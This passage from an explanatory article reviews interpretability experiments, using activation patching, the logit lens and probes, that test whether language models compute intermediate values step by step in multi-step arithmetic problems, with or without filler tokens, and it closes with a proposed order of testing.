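If the model computes b at its equation and passes it along to the answer, the hidden states of the tokens in between should contain b. Replacing those states with the partner problem's would then change b from 5 to 3, and the model would answer 1 + 3 = 4. Neither problem has that answer, so it would almost certainly come from the partner's b.

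Five such tokens lie between the end of b's equation and the position where the model produces the answer. Shalev Merin replaced all five, after every layer, in 1,000 pairs for each of the two numbers in b's equation. As a control, Shalev Merin patched in the same way only the token of the number that differed between the two problems, such as the 4 and the 2 in the example.

The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer. In pairs with different answers, that is simply the partner's answer.

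| Hidden states replaced | Pairs with equal answers | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The number that differs | 88% to 90% | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| All five tokens in between | 0.2% to 0.3% | 8.1% to 8.3% |

The control worked, so the patching could change the answer, but the tokens in between almost never carried b by itself. However, patching between problems with equal answers can't detect whether the model had already finished the calculation. If it had, those tokens would carry a 6 in both problems, and replacing one 6 with another would change nothing.

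Shalev Merin added pairs with different answers for this reason. The effect for these pairs was 8%, which is above zero but below the 10% that the study required for a positive result, so it remains unclear whether the model carries a weak early version of the answer. Most of the effect came from the equals sign, the last of the five tokens.

Another set of patches replaced the differing number's hidden state after a single layer. Patching after layer 22 of 28 still changed the answer in 40% to 70% of pairs, but patching after layer 23 changed it in only 1% to 2%. The position that produces the answer therefore seems to get much of its information from the numbers' own tokens, late in the network.

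### What the patching says about shortcuts

The results are evidence against one form of step-by-step solving, in which the model computes b at b's equation and then passes the value on. They are consistent with number chaining, and they resemble the patching map of GPT-2 medium after training on shuffled premises, where information seemed to flow directly from the number tokens to the answer.

The model could also collect the numbers at the answer position, work out b there, and then work out a. It could calculate a and b at once or, as Shalev Merin mentions, recall the answer to a familiar combination of three digits. The patching can't distinguish between these methods. It also covers only one model, and only problems that the model solved.

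The problems also can't rule out chaining. In two-step problems, a subtrahend step always comes last in the calculation, so own-operator chaining gets only the sign of the answer wrong. No answer in this set is negative, so a model that chained the numbers and dropped the minus sign would solve every problem. The same patching would be much more informative on three-step problems with a subtrahend step in the middle.

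### Reading values over filler tokens

There is stronger evidence of step-by-step calculation in larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) looked inside two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). The models answered after filler tokens, such as a row of dots.

One of their tasks uses equations whose variables have nonsense names. A prompt might state that bec = 50 and cad = 2bec - 21, include some irrelevant variables, and ask for 2cad - 29. The successive values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's on a slightly easier version from 18.4% to 36.4%.

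Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens instead of training a probe. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and shows which tokens score highest. It isn't trained on intermediate values, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to add two copied numbers. They combined the readings from the second half of the layers and all the filler tokens into one ranked list per problem.

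When DeepSeek V3 solved a problem, the value of the variable in the question (79 in the example) was one of the top two numbers 82.1% of the time. The value at each of the five steps was among the top ten tokens 51% to 97% of the time, depending on the step. The first value is printed in the prompt and the last is the answer, so only the three in between are evidence of intermediate calculation.

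Those three are still informative. Adding and subtracting the printed numbers gives 50 - 21 - 29 = 0, so chaining fails. A model could skip the 79 by calculating 4 × 50 - 2 × 21 - 29 = 129, but then nothing obvious would lead it to favour 79 along the way.

To test whether the filler affects the answer, Brauer and colleagues replaced the information that later tokens read from 100 filler dots with the information from another problem. The two problems had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The swap changed the answer in 34.7% of 409 pairs, but produced the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. However, that answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the possible next tokens.

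DeepSeek V3 therefore used something stored at the dots, though the swap more often disrupted the answer than replaced it. The 6.4% is close to the 8% that Shalev Merin classed as unclear. In both experiments the model could still read the original numbers in the prompt, so a low figure doesn't mean that the replaced tokens are unimportant.

### Why size and extra tokens may matter

The two sets of results come from different models, problems and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Model size is one possible reason for the difference. Even without filler, DeepSeek V3's steps appeared in order through the layers at the answer position, much as they did in the trained Mistral model. Yu found no such sequence in Qwen2.5-72B.

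The number of layers can't explain this, because Qwen2.5-72B has 80 and DeepSeek V3 only about 60. A model with more parameters might need fewer layers for each step, but nobody has tested that on these problems. Size alone also doesn't make filler useful, since Brauer and colleagues found that a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained nothing from it on their addition tasks.

Extra tokens could also help by giving the model more places to gather information from the equations and hold values. The model can gather this information at a filler token in one layer and use the result at later tokens in the next layer. The number of layers still limits the length of a chain of calculations, even with a longer row of dots. Brauer and colleagues' readings fit this explanation, since the steps appeared in the same order of layers with 25 dots as without them, but were spread out over the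 dots.

The five tokens that Shalev Merin replaced offered much less room, and a two-step problem with single digits may not need any. A fairer comparison would give one model the same equations with and without filler, and use the same patching and readout in both conditions.

### An order of work

Internal evidence is most useful on problems where the shortcuts give wrong answers, so a tester should begin with the model's answers.

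1. Give the model diagnostic problems and compare its errors with what each shortcut predicts. Keep the problems it solves for patching. With closed models such as GPT and Claude, outside researchers have to stop here because they can't see the hidden states.

2. Patch the problems that the model solves. The pair below extends Shalev Merin's design to three steps, with a subtrahend step in the middle.

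| | Premises | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a = 6 + 2, b = 13 - a, c = 4 + b | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Partner | a = 3 + 2, b = 13 - a, c = 1 + b | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Because the second equation is the same in both problems, replacing its tokens' hidden states after every layer with those from the partner problem transfers only what the model has carried over from the first equation. If the answer depends on that information, it should change from 9 to 4 + 8 = 12. If the model sends the numbers straight to the answer position, the answer should stay at 9. Replacing the hidden states of the 6 with those of the partner's 3 should also give 12. If it doesn't, the patching isn't working, and a 9 in the first test isn't evidence for either explanation.

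An answer of 12 would show that the model had carried either a or b through the second equation, but not which one. Lin and colleagues' control, which changes the numbers but keeps b the same, could help distinguish the two cases. Pairs with different final answers are also necessary, in case the model finishes the calculation early.

3. Use probes or the logit lens to suggest which layers and tokens to patch, and to see in what order values appear. A tester who reports a probe's accuracy should also report how well it reads a variable that the question doesn't need. If the two scores are about the same, the probe hasn't shown that the model treats the needed value any differently.
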